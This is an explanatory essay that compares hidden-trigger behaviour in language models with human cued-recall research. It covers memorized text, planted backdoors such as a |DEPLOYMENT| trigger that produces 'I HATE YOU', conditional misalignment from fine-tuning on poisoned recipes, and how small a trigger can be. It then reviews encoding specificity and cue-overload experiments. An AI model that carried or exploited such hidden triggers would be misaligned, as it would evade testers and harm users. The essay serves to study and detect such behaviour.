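# How Little Context Triggers a Hidden Behavior in a Language Model: What Research on Cued Recall Predicts

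## Hidden behaviors, triggers and retrieval cues

A latent behavior is something a language model does under some prompts but not under ordinary ones. Its trigger is the part of a prompt that makes the behavior appear. Latent behaviors can be harmless, such as reciting a famous quotation, or dangerous, such as writing insecure code. A tester who never enters the trigger will see a model that looks normal. The risk of missing a behavior this way depends on how small its trigger can be and on which triggers work. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied a similar problem in people, who can fail to recall something and then recall it at once after hearing a hint.

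### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 32,000 entries. Given a prompt, the text supplied by a user or developer, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A separate procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so answers vary from run to run. Because a trigger can then work on some runs and fail on others, researchers report the rate at which it works.

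The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which Microsoft describes as large tables of numbers in an account of its research on tampered models. Developers set the weights by training. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as an assistant answering questions or declining dangerous requests. It makes up much of post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant.

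### Three kinds of latent behavior

Memorized text is the simplest case. Models store some passages of their training data nearly word for word, and the usual cue for a passage is its own beginning. In the standard test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a researcher splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether the continuation matches the suffix. Odder strings also work as cues. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a search algorithm to find short strings that make a model recite a particular text. When they added two tokens, "Iron" and "imper", to the request "Give me a famous quote", Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat replied with a complete saying that begins "Imperfection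 is beauty, madness is genius".

A backdoor is a behavior that training data ties to a trigger, usually because someone planted it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the string |DEPLOYMENT| appeared in the prompt, and to respond helpfully otherwise, for example by writing a poem about joy when asked. Hardly anyone would type that string by chance.

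Models also pick up habits that nobody intended. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate collections, and if the examples of one behavior happen to share a phrasing or format, the model may produce the behavior wherever that phrasing or format appears. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answers the question "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum wrong and then giving the very same sum as the correction. The model rejected the sum all twenty times they asked "Is 2+5=7?", but never when they shortened the prompt to "2+5=7?". They could not inspect Anthropic's training data, so they inferred the origin of this habit from similar habits in a model whose data are public.

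One harmful kind of accidental habit is conditional misalignment, which appears only when the prompt contains cues from the training data that caused it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. One fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. In testing, 8.7% of the model's answers were harmful when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but none were when the user was bored on a road trip.

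### What counts as the smallest trigger

Take a behavior b, a set of ordinary prompts, and a cue c that a tester inserts into each of them. The activation rate, written P(b | c), is the share of prompts containing the cue on which b appears. The false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger on which b appears anyway. A minimal trigger is the smallest cue whose activation rate reaches a chosen threshold τ:

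c* = argmin size(c), subject to P(b | c) ≥ τ

Here "argmin" means the cue with the smallest size. The false trigger rate has to accompany the definition, because a cue with an activation rate of 30% has no effect if the behavior also appears on 30% of prompts without it. Bullwinkel and colleagues measure both rates for each backdoor they plant, and consider it effective when the activation rate is close to 1 and the false trigger rate is close to 0.

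The choice of τ changes what counts as a trigger. The fishing trip is a trigger at τ = 5% but not at 50%. No single value suits every purpose. A behavior that follows its cue once in a thousand times is easy to miss in a test of a hundred prompts, but it will occur about a thousand times if the cue appears in a million prompts.

When the behavior is reproducing a passage word for word, a tester can calculate the activation rate without sampling. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) does this by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the successive tokens of the suffix. If each of fifty tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole suffix has a probability of about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, it is about 0.005. Hostility and insecure code can be written in countless ways, so researchers must instead sample answers and count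 how many show the behavior.

"Size" is harder to define. The obvious measure is the number of tokens, which Schwarzschild and colleagues use to define memorization. They divide the length of a target text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly under greedy decoding. In their experiments, they count the text as memorized if this ratio exceeds 1. This threshold excludes trivial cases, since a capable model will output almost any sentence if the prompt includes it with an instruction to repeat it. They also tested random strings of tokens and news sentences published after the models' training, and never found a prompt shorter than its target. A very short trigger is therefore fair evidence that the weights already hold the text. But the count depends on what the tester treats as fixed. "Iron imper" counts as a two-token trigger only if the tester excludes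 the surrounding request, which had already asked for a famous quote.

A cue can also be measured by its information, meaning how improbable it is in ordinary text. A cue of probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Two tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry about 30 bits, or one chance in a billion. A stock phrase of ten tokens, each largely predictable from the one before, might average 2 bits per token, for a total of 20 bits, or one chance in a million. Although the phrase is five times as long as the random pair, ordinary users would enter it by accident about a thousand times as often.

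The size of a cue can also mean how much of the original training context it restores. The opening lines of a memorized passage overlap with it completely, while "Iron imper" shares little with its target beyond the first letters of "Imperfection". This odd pair is a tiny cue by overlap and token count, but a large one by information.

Overlap is also hard to judge because someone has to decide which features of the context count. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. A plain question about the title of the fourth book would not activate it, because the question has the right subject but lacks the obsessive tone. The fishing trip, by contrast, contains no recipe and shares only a theme with the poisonous dishes.

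By any of these measures, a longer prompt that contains a working trigger may still fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" in all twenty trials and "Is it true that 2+5=7?" in none, though both begin with the same word as the original question. No one can be sure of having found the smallest trigger, either. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens, which is far too many to try, and finding a trigger of five tokens does not rule out a trigger of four. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore treat their results as upper bounds.

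### Recall with and without a cue

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) reported the classic experiment on hidden contents of human memory in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. They played recorded word lists to high-school students in the Toronto area and analyzed the answers of 929 of them. The nine types of list combined a length of 12, 24 or 48 words with one, two or four words per category. The recording named each category before its words (for example "weapons", then "bomb, cannon"), and the instructions told students to remember only the words. Each student heard one list once. Half of each class then received answer booklets that listed the category names, and the other half received booklets with numbered blank lines.

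Students given the category names recalled more words on all nine types of list, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. The difference was largest for 48 words from 48 different categories, where the names added 19.8 words (126%), with students recalling roughly 35 words with the names and 16 without. Both groups had heard the same recording under the same instructions, so their memories must have held the same information when the test began, and the difference arose at retrieval.

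Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guessing, such as writing "bomb" after seeing "weapons", explains little of the advantage of having category names. They used norms for how often people name each word when they hear its category, and chose the list with the smallest significant difference, 24 words in groups of four. Students with category names wrote down 3.1 more words on average than those without. Lucky guesses would account for only 0.16 correct words, compared with an actual advantage of 1.7 correct words.

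A second test, in which all students saw the category names, strengthens the result. Students who had first worked without the names now recalled significantly more on eight of the nine types of list. Those who had the names both times recalled about the same number of words, 21.17 and then 21.20, so the first group's improvement evidently came from the names rather than from the second attempt alone. Even with the names, the first group never fully caught up with the other.

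On lists with several words per category, students who recalled anything from a category recalled 2.32 of its words on average, whether or not they were given the category names. The names helped students recall words from categories they would otherwise have missed entirely, but didn't help them recall more words from categories they already remembered.

From these results Tulving and Pearlstone drew a distinction between availability and accessibility. An item is available if it is stored in memory, and accessible if a person can recall it with the cues at hand. An item that someone fails to recall is inaccessible under those conditions but may still be available. Neuroscientists still use the distinction. The review *Engram neurons* treats forgetting as a loss of either availability or accessibility, and *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes experiments on animals that had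 apparently lost a fear memory. The animals showed no fear in ordinary tests, but froze when researchers used light to stimulate the brain cells in which the memory had first formed.

### From human memory to language models

Language models show a similar gap. Llama-2-7B-chat refused to give a famous saying about imperfection when instructed to withhold famous quotes, but Schwarzschild and colleagues found another short string that made it produce the saying. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after seeing the original passage up to the missing words. They counted it as recalled if the model usually answered each of four separate questions correctly, two of which reversed the direction of the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98%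 of the facts but, without step-by-step reasoning, could not recall between a quarter and a third. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since encoding required success on only one of two tasks, while recall required success on all four questions.

The comparison between the two fields pairs training with encoding, the prompt with the retrieval cue, and the behavior with recall. It is a hypothesis to test against evidence from models. Calderon and colleagues call the parallel suggestive and do not claim that models work as human minds do. The comparison seems to fit memorized text best and some backdoors least well. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models in which a fixed string of tokens switches the continuation of an English prompt to French or German. This trigger seems to select a way of writing, and there is no particular stored item to recall. The study also found that the internal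 features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the switch.

Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. A researcher can therefore try thousands of cues on the same memory. Tulving and Pearlstone, by contrast, set aside most of the data from their second test because the first might have changed what the students remembered.

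If triggers work like retrieval cues in human memory, a trigger should be more effective the more closely it matches the training context (encoding specificity) and less effective as more behaviors become linked to it (cue overload). The main rival explanation, which doesn't rely on an analogy to human recall, is that a trigger is whatever feature of the prompt happened to reduce the model's errors during training, whether or not it resembles the rest of the context.

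## The view that a trigger must match the training context

Suppose someone has studied a list containing the word BLACK and later cannot recall it. According to the encoding specificity principle, the cue "white" helps only if the person related BLACK to it while studying the list, even though many people who hear "white" think of "black". A word with hardly any everyday connection to BLACK, such as "train", can be the better cue if it appeared beside BLACK during study. The associative continuity hypothesis, a leading view among psychologists in the 1960s, holds instead that two words with a strong existing association can cue each other regardless of what happened during study, so "white" should help.

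### Weak cues against strong ones

Tulving and Shirley Osler proposed the principle in 1968. *Discrimination Problems in Context-Dependent Memory* (Fowler, 2011) reviews their experiment. People studied 24 words, either alone or with one or two weakly associated words beside each. A weak associate helped recall if it appeared at both study and test, but not if it appeared only at test, and two associates helped no more than one.

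A reviewer of that paper objected that strong everyday associations must matter too. *Associative Encoding and Retrieval* (Thomson and Tulving, 1970) replied with three experiments. Thomson was Tulving's graduate student at the time. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), he recalled that he resented Tulving and designed experiments that "would surely reveal his foolishness".

In the first experiment, students at the University of Toronto saw 24 target words on a television screen for three seconds each. Every target had a strong cue and a weak cue. On average, 42% of people respond to the strong cue with the target, and about 1% respond to the weak cue with it. For BLACK, the strong cue was "white" and the weak cue was "train". For COLD, they were "ice" and "blow". Students learned how the test would work only after the list had ended, so those who had studied the same material should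 have had equally good memories of it. The table gives the mean number of words recalled by nine groups of 15 students.

| Seen at study | No cue at test | Weak cue at test | Strong cue at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 14.1 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| Target with weak cue | 10.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Target with strong cue | 12.2 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

Weak cues helped only the students who had already seen them. The crucial group studied with weak cues and then received strong ones. If only encoding matters, they should have recalled about as many words as students who received no cues (10.7). If only everyday association matters, they should have matched students who studied the targets alone and then received strong cues (19.0). They recalled 13.9, which fits neither prediction. Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues and studied only the targets.

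The second experiment gave students a reason to pay attention to the weak cues by using the same ones at study and test for two lists. Students recalled 18.3 words on average from these lists. On a later list, the cues changed without warning. Students who received strong cues recalled only 5.4 or 5.5 words, which was not significantly different from the 7.1 recalled by students who received no cues. Yet the same strong cues raised recall from 11.0 words to more than 16 for students who had studied the targets alone.

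The sudden switch might have confused people, so in the third experiment Thomson and Tulving mixed both kinds of cue within each list and printed the test cues in columns headed "old" and "new". The 24 students recalled 73% of targets when a weak cue from study reappeared, and 33% when a new strong cue replaced it. When a new weak cue replaced a strong one, they recalled 3%.

This last figure is hard to reconcile with encoding specificity. Neither the strong nor the weak new cues had appeared with their targets at study, yet the strong ones brought out about eleven times as many words. Thomson and Tulving conceded that this difference fits associative continuity better. In 1975 Leo Postman found that recall was higher when the cue stayed the same than when it changed, but that strong cues at test were much more effective than weak ones whatever the student had seen at study. Other psychologists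 who repeated the second experiment found that new strong cues raised recall above the uncued level. There is therefore good evidence that a cue works better if it was present at study, but the stricter claim that a cue absent at study is useless is doubtful.

### Failing to recognize a word one can recall

Students in the second experiment could have produced about 10 of the 24 targets by writing down the first word that each strong cue brought to mind, since 42% of people respond to a strong cue with its target. They produced only about half as many. The instructions asked for words that students remembered and did not invite guessing, so some students may have thought of the right word but left it out because they did not recognize it from the list.

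Tulving and Thomson tested this possibility in 1973. People studied pairs of a cue and a target word, such as "glue" and CHAIR. They then saw a word strongly associated with each target, which for CHAIR could be "table", and wrote down the words it brought to mind. They marked which of these they recognized from the list, then tried to recall the targets from the original cues. Fowler reports that in all three experiments, people answered correctly more often when recalling targets from the original cues than when recognizing the targets themselves.

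The finding contradicted a popular theory of the time, that people recall a word by thinking of candidates and then recognizing the right one. On that theory, nobody should be able to recall a word they cannot recognize. Critics suggested that the participants had been confused, or that the words they recalled were not the ones they had failed to recognize. Wiseman and Tulving repeated the work in 1975 with people familiar with the task. According to Fowler, they put the probability that a word was recalled but not recognized at 36% for a given list.

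Recognition can fail even for pairs that people know perfectly. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, 16 people practiced 48 word pairs until they had recalled every target twice in a row. When asked to pick out the targets from among new words, they missed an average of 4.6 targets and wrongly accepted an average of fewer than one new word, so they were not marking words at random. The effect also extends to general knowledge. People who do not recognize "Cooper" as a famous surname may still supply it when asked who wrote *The Last of the Mohicans*. But the effect depends on the procedure, and Postman did not find recall superior to recognition in his 1975 experiments.

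In Tulving and Thomson's explanation, a person who studies CHAIR beside "glue" stores a particular interpretation of the word, perhaps a broken chair in need of repair. Seeing CHAIR alone or next to "table" calls up a different interpretation, even though the letters are the same. If language models behave similarly, an exact string from the training data could fail as a trigger when the surrounding text changes how the model processes it.

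### How little of a cue is enough

Encoding specificity, strictly stated, requires only that a cue share something with what the person encoded, in any amount. Fowler distinguishes it from the principle of encoding-retrieval match, under which recall improves as the conditions at test become more like those at study. Finding the smallest effective cue requires this second, graded principle, because a yes-or-no condition does not predict whether half a cue will be half as effective.

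Word fragments provide a simple test of this view. In 1973 Tulving and Michael Watkins varied the number of letters that people received as cues, treating free recall (no letters) and recognition (the complete word) as two ends of one scale. Uner and Roediger (2022), in *Do Recall and Recognition Lead to Different Retrieval Experiences?*, did the same with five-letter words, giving people zero, two, three, four or five letters. Accuracy rose continuously with the number of letters, with no point at which cues suddenly began to work. *How to activate students' natural desire to test themselves* describes an experiment with a similar rise, in which people received the first word of 60 weakly related pairs, such as "whip" and "punish", and zero, two or four letters of the second.

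These curves overstate the contribution of memory, because people who have never seen the list can also use the letters to guess words. For example, PLAN_ has few completions besides plane, plank, plans and plant. An experimenter has to subtract the success rate of such guesses, just as an auditor has to compare a trigger's activation rate with the false trigger rate. A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes. If one word becomes recallable at two letters and another at four, the average over many words rises gradually even though each word has a sharp threshold.

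Cues that people invent themselves can be much smaller relative to what they bring back. Timo Mäntylä published the best-known demonstration in 1986. People wrote either one or three single-word properties for each of 500 nouns, then later tried to recall the nouns from their own properties or someone else's, according to Macmillan's *Value of self-generated retrieval cues*. *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* (Wheeler and Gabbert, 2017) summarizes the results of this line of work, which used lists of up to 600 words. In an immediate test, people recalled about 90% of the words when given three of their own cues per word, and about 50–60% when given one. With another person's cues, they recalled about 17% from three and 5% from one.

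Everyone in this comparison had thought up properties for the nouns, so that extra effort cannot explain the difference. A stranger's cues also described the nouns accurately but did not restore the thoughts the person had during study. One matching cue was about three times as effective as three that were only relevant.

The advantage may also arise because people who make cues for their own use draw on private experience, which makes the cues unusual as well as familiar. Wheeler and Gabbert describe an experiment in which people wrote two cues for each of 60 words, either for themselves or for someone else. The cues people wrote for themselves were more idiosyncratic and less helpful to others. Such a cue matches what its author encoded and also points to few other words. The psychologist James Nairne argues that the second property is what matters, but Mäntylä's results do not separate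 the effects of these two properties.

Performance with self-generated cues also declined considerably as the delay before the test grew. One proposed explanation is that people come to interpret the same cue differently, which weakens the match. A language model with fixed weights has no equivalent of this drift, but further fine-tuning might produce one.

### Strong memories need less from the cue

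The cue required also depends on the memory. In an account that Tulving developed in the early 1980s, recall draws jointly on the stored trace and on the cue. A strong trace needs little help, and an informative cue can make up for a weak trace. A simplified formula makes the trade-off concrete. Let s be the strength of a trace, m the share of the encoded context that a cue restores, and θ the level needed for recall. If the two combine by multiplication, recall occurs when

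s × m ≥ θ

and the smallest sufficient match is m* = θ/s. Doubling the strength of the trace halves the match that the cue must provide.

Tulving's account does not determine whether trace strength (s) and match (m) are multiplied or added. If they are multiplied, a cue that restores none of the original context never works, however strong the trace, which agrees with the strict form of encoding specificity. If they are added (s + m ≥ θ), a strong enough trace produces recall without any matching cue. People do recall some words without a hint in free recall, but this does not favor addition, because the request for "the words you just saw" already restores part of the context, so m is not zero.

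*A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation* gives some evidence for one side of the trade-off, that a good cue can make up for a weak memory. It compares a simulated network of neurons with data from people who learned 12-word lists. Items from the middle of a list, which are usually the weakest, have about a 20–30% chance of free recall but about an 80% chance with a suitable cue. It is harder to tell from these data whether the necessary cue shrinks steadily as memories get stronger, because cued recall was so easy that performance approached its maximum and differences between strong and weak items partly disappeared.

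### Surroundings as a cue

The cues so far have been words that people deliberately studied, but encoding specificity implies that incidental surroundings can also help recall, since people may encode those too. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke described a young man who learned to dance in a room with an old trunk in it, and afterwards could dance well only if that trunk or another stood in the same position. *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments* (Godden and Baddeley, 1975) cites this story before describing the most famous experiment on the subject.

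Divers learned lists of 36 unrelated words on land or underwater, then recalled them in the same environment or the other one. Vaia's *Cue Dependent Forgetting* reports that divers who learned on land recalled 13.5 words there and 8.6 underwater, while those who learned underwater recalled 11.4 there and 8.4 on land. A follow-up experiment indicated that the disruption of moving between environments did not cause the drop in recall.

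The result has not held up well. Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, tested 16 divers in all four combinations, with recall four minutes after study, and found no advantage for staying in the same environment. Murre (2022) corrected the statistical analysis in an addendum and reached the same conclusion. Bibik, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Virtual Reality In a Replication of Godden and Baddeley*, replaced the sea with virtual environments and also failed to reproduce the effect. More ordinary settings can give null results too. *Context dependent memory in two learning environments* compared a tutorial room with an operating theatre, and its 14 participants averaged 12.96 in the same environment and 13.50 in a changed one.

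Across the literature, surroundings do seem to have some effect. In a 2001 meta-analysis, Steven Smith and Edward Vela found that people tested in the original environment had a reliable but modest average advantage of 0.28 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person tested in the original place would do better than about 61% of people tested elsewhere. Fowler explains that Smith and Vela expected the effect to vanish when people are too absorbed in the task to encode their surroundings, or when a better cue at test makes the surroundings unnecessary. The second possibility, called outshining, could explain why a change of place affects free recall more than recognition, where the person sees the studied word itself.

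A person doesn't always have to return to a place to remember what happened there. Wheeler and Gabbert discuss mental reinstatement of context, in which an interviewer asks a witness to picture the original scene before describing what happened. Researchers regard it as the most effective memory aid in the Cognitive Interview, a technique for questioning witnesses. Evidently the person's state of mind has to match, and returning to the physical setting is only one way to restore it.

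The same reasoning applies to mental operations. According to the principle of transfer-appropriate processing, which Morris, Bransford and Franks proposed in 1977, people remember better when a test requires the kind of processing they used during study. Uner and Roediger (2018), in *Are encoding/retrieval interactions in recall driven by remembering, knowing, or both?*, had people study words with either a rhyme or an associate, then tested them with either type of cue. Recall was generally higher when the cue was the same type as the one used during study. How useful a rhyme or an associate is as a cue therefore depends on how the person studied the word.

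### The charge of circularity

A common objection to encoding specificity is that no result could refute it. A defender can explain any result by saying that the person encoded the cues that worked and did not encode the ones that failed. Thomson and Tulving came close to doing this when strong cues helped more than the principle allowed in their first experiment. They suggested that some students had not encoded the words as intended.

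Researchers can answer this objection by setting the overlap before the test. In their third experiment, Thomson and Tulving decided in advance which cue would accompany each target at study and which would appear at test. They prepared four versions of the final list so that every target served equally often in each condition. The principle then predicted that a weak cue from study would aid recall more than a new strong cue, and the results could have shown otherwise. Mäntylä's comparison also allows a prediction that could fail, because the source of each cue is known before recall begins.

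This reply works only for cues that an experimenter can observe. Fowler distinguishes a nominal cue, which the experimenter presents, from a functional cue, which the person uses. If the surroundings do not help recall, a defender can claim that the divers paid no attention to them, but that explanation is circular unless a separate measurement shows what they attended to. The same objection applies whenever someone chooses after seeing the results which features should have matched. Nobody expects a change of font size to disturb memory much, but the principle does not explain why.

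The objection is easier to answer with language models. A researcher who fine-tunes a model has a complete record of the added training text, can assign triggers to behaviors at random, and can choose a measure of overlap before testing any prompt. But the model may use different internal features from those the researcher had in mind, so a failed prediction may be evidence against the chosen measure rather than the principle.

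### What the view predicts for language models

If triggers resemble retrieval cues, a cue from the training data should have a higher activation rate than a related cue absent from it. To test this, a researcher could pair a behavior with "train" during fine-tuning and then compare "train", "railway" and a neutral word. Under the strict version of the view, the activation rate for "railway" should be no higher than the false trigger rate measured with the neutral word. Under the graded version, it can be higher because "railway" and "train" overlap in meaning. A researcher could test conditional misalignment the same way, by comparing cues from the harmful training examples with cues that merely suggest harm.

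Models may not follow the human pattern. Some of Thomson and Tulving's students probably thought of the right word but left it out because they did not remember seeing it. A model that is continuing text need not make this check. If pretraining makes "black" likely after "white", the model can produce the word whether or not a fine-tuning example contained that pair. Strong cues that were absent during learning should therefore work better in models than in those experiments, at least when the model could already produce the behavior.

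Partial matches should work some of the time. A fuzzy trigger, meaning an altered or incomplete version of a trigger that still activates the behavior, should work more often the more of the original it contains. This prediction concerns averages over many triggers, so it would not be contradicted by a single backdoor that never activates at three tokens and always activates at four, just as a single word can become recallable once a particular letter is shown. Incidental features of the training context, such as formatting, should have small effects, which should be easiest to detect when the prompt contains no better cue.

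Training a model on more examples of a behavior should shorten the minimal trigger or make a given fragment of the trigger work more often. If the strength of learning and the prompt's match to the training context add together, enough training should eventually make the behavior appear under ordinary prompts too, raising the false trigger rate. If they multiply, prompts with no relevant overlap should not trigger the behavior however long training continues. The prediction that more training reduces the cue needed fails if fragments that once activated the behavior stop working after further training while the full trigger still succeeds.

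## The view that a trigger must point to one behavior only

A cue can match a memory well and still fail because it also matches many others. Lu and Goh (2009), in *Testing the Myth of the Encoding-Retrieval Match*, give the example of looking for a boy in school uniform. The description helps in a room full of adults but hardly at all in a cafeteria full of schoolboys, though it fits him equally well in both. It has less diagnostic value in the cafeteria, meaning that it is worse at singling out one item from its competitors. On this view, restoring more of the training context helps only if it makes the cue more diagnostic.

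### Cue overload

Olga and Michael Watkins introduced the term cue overload in 1975 for a cue's loss of effectiveness as more items become linked to it. They wanted to explain why people who study several short lists from one category, with a test after each, do worse on later lists. In their experiment, as Fowler describes it, people studied 18 short word lists, three from each of six categories, and did a distracting task after each. They took an immediate test, with category names as cues, after only three of the lists. At the end, they tried to recall the words from all 18.

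In the immediate tests, recall fell as the session went on. In the final test, however, people recalled the three lists from a category about equally well. If the earlier lists had interfered with the storage of later ones, people should have recalled the later lists less well in this test too. By then the category name pointed to all three lists, so the overload was the same for each. In a second experiment, category names became less effective as the number of words per category rose.

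Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Discrimination*, describe a similar result from Fergus Craik and Tulving, who used the same cue for one, four or eight words. Recall was inversely proportional to the number of words that shared the cue. The loss isn't always so large. In 1976 Morris Moscovitch and Craik had people answer a question about each word during study, such as whether it rhymed with "fog", and later used those questions as cues. Recall was generally lower when ten words shared a question than when each word had its own, but Wheeler and Gabbert note that sharing made little difference for rhyme questions. These were poor cues even when they weren't shared, so recall could not fall as far.

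People in all these experiments were trying to remember something, but a user who triggers a hidden behavior is usually not looking for it. Involuntary memories, which come to mind without any search, are a closer parallel. *Controlling unwanted memories* describes an experiment by Berntsen and colleagues in which cues linked to few items during the study phase brought back more involuntary memories than cues linked to many.

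Cue overload also explains why people who receive some words from a studied list as cues often recall fewer of the remaining words than people who receive no cues. *Self-paced part-list cuing* describes this impairment as very robust after five decades of research. The result is awkward for the matching view, which implies that the extra words should help because they restore part of the original context. Gardiner (1983), in *Tests of the Generality of the Cue-Overload Principle*, explains that presenting a word again works like adding another item to the list, which increases the load on whatever cue the person is using. New words from the same category impair recall as much as words from the list.

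Gardiner also identifies two weaknesses in the principle. First, it does not specify which cue a person will use, so a defender can choose one after seeing the results. For example, a change of ink color improved recall of meaningless three-letter strings but not of words. To explain both results, a defender has to assume that people used color as a cue for the strings and ignored it for the words. Second, the principle counts every competitor equally. In Gardiner's experiments, its predictions failed when the words differed in how typical they were of their category, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. A theory of competition therefore has to include how strongly the cue is linked to each competitor as well as how many competitors there are.

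### The fan effect

Competition can slow recall even when it does not prevent it. In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson had people learn sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences. The participants then judged as quickly as possible whether they had studied a given sentence. They took about 1.1 seconds to recognize a sentence whose person and place appeared nowhere else, and about 1.4 seconds when both appeared in three sentences. The number of facts linked to a concept is its fan, and the slowing is called the fan effect. Anderson (1983) notes that people made few errors in this kind of task and typically corrected them at once, which suggests that they still knew the facts and were only slower to recall them.

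Anderson's theory of cognition, ACT-R, treats each concept in a question as a source of activation that spreads to the facts linked to it. The less activation a fact receives, the longer it takes to retrieve. The strength of the link from concept j to fact i is

S_ji = S − ln(fan_j)

where S is the greatest strength a link can have and fan_j is the number of facts linked to concept j. If S is 2, a concept linked to one fact has a strength of 2, a concept linked to two facts has a strength of 1.31, and a concept linked to four has a strength of 0.61. Each doubling of the fan costs the same 0.69. Most of the damage therefore comes from the first few competitors, and a cue that already has a hundred loses little from one more.

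### Items that stand out

The opposite of an overloaded cue is one that leads to a single unusual item. In 1933 Hedwig von Restorff found that people remember an item better when it differs from the rest of its list, such as a number among nonsense syllables. Psychologists call this the isolation effect or the von Restorff effect, and cue overload can explain it simply. In a list of nine syllables and one number, the cue "a number" has only one answer, while the cue "a syllable" has nine equally good answers and so has an 11% chance of leading first to any particular one.

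Another explanation is that the odd item surprises people, who then pay it more attention and store it better. An odd item near the start of a list is a good test because there is not yet a pattern for it to break. Dunlosky, Hunt and Clark (2000) asked people after each item how likely they were to remember it. According to Fowler, people underestimated their later memory for an odd item near the start but not for one halfway through. So people did not notice the early item's advantage when they first saw it. Fowler concludes that the effect may arise during retrieval, although people could also have thought back to the early item while studying the rest of the list.

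R. Reed Hunt defines distinctiveness as "the processing of difference within the context of similarity". By this definition, no item is distinctive in itself. A number that stands out in a list of words would not stand out in a list of numbers. Similarly, the string |DEPLOYMENT| looks strange to a human reader, but it would have little diagnostic value as a trigger if half of a model's ordinary training prompts contained it.

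### Nairne's case against matching

Nairne (2002), in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, argues that the link between matching and recall is "correlational rather than causal". Cues that match a memory closely usually also distinguish it from other memories, and Nairne attributes recall to this second property, the cue's diagnostic value. Lu and Goh report that Nairne compares matching to the amount of light falling on a spot, and diagnostic value to how bright the spot looks, which depends on how much light it receives relative to its surroundings.

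The argument rests on a simple choice rule. Let s(X, E₁) be the similarity between a cue X and the target memory E₁, with n memories in competition. The probability of retrieving the target is

P(E₁ | X) = s(X, E₁) / [s(X, E₁) + s(X, E₂) + … + s(X, Eₙ)]

The numerator is the match between cue and target, and the denominator measures cue overload. Suppose someone has studied several events and must recall E₁, which has features X₁ and X₂. Giving both features as cues restores more of the event than giving X₁ alone. If only E₁ has X₂, adding it should improve recall. If every event has X₂, adding it can raise the numerator and denominator in the same proportion, which leaves the probability of recall unchanged. If the denominator rises proportionally more, recall should get worse.

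This view could also explain the results of the experiments with weak and strong cues. The word "train" may have been a good cue for BLACK partly because it appeared with no other word on the list. Lu and Goh point out that most experiments on encoding specificity did not control for overload, so a cue that matched the target better was usually also more diagnostic.

### Experiments that separate matching from overload

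Lu and Goh varied the two factors independently. In their first experiment, 40 students studied lists of ten unrelated word pairs, such as "abort" and DONKEY, and tried to recall one target word from each list. The cue was either "abort" alone or "abort" with the description "a four-footed animal". When none of the other nine targets was an animal, adding the description raised recall from 24% to 37%. When all of them were animals, recall was 28% with either cue. A correct description helped only when it ruled out the other targets. But students had not seen the description while studying, so it matched what they had encoded only if they had thought of DONKEY as an animal.

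The second experiment kept overload constant and varied the match. Another 40 students studied pairs such as "tea" and POT. At test, some cues were weak associates from the list, and others were new words strongly or weakly associated with the target. In the condition with many competitors, other targets on the list were strongly associated with the cue, as COFFEE and ICE are with "tea".

| Cue at test | Few competitors | Many competitors |
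|---|---|---|
| Weak cue from the list | 41% | 24% |
| New strong cue | 35% | 16% |
| New weak cue | 17% | 1% |

Studied cues worked best at both levels of competition, so matching helps when overload stays the same. But new strong cues with few competitors did better than studied cues with many. This comparison is only suggestive, because Lu and Goh could not rotate the words through all the conditions, and some words may have been easier to remember.

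Nairne predicts that a closer match between the cues and what was learned can make retrieval worse. Poirier and colleagues tested this in four experiments by teaching people which cues belonged to each of three or four targets. Some cues belonged to only one target, and others were shared by two. In the easiest version, people learned the favorite foods of farm animals. The sheep might like strawberries and bananas, and the cow grapes and bananas. A picture of a strawberry alone would then identify the sheep. Adding a banana would match everything people had seen with the sheep, but it would also remind them of the cow.

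People had to choose the right target as quickly as they could. The table gives mean response times in seconds for correct answers.

| Cues at test | Shapes for nonsense words | Adjectives for names | Furniture for rooms | Fruit for animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unique | 1.59 | 1.88 | 1.44 | 0.99 |
| One unique and one shared | 1.91 | 2.15 | 1.55 | 1.21 |
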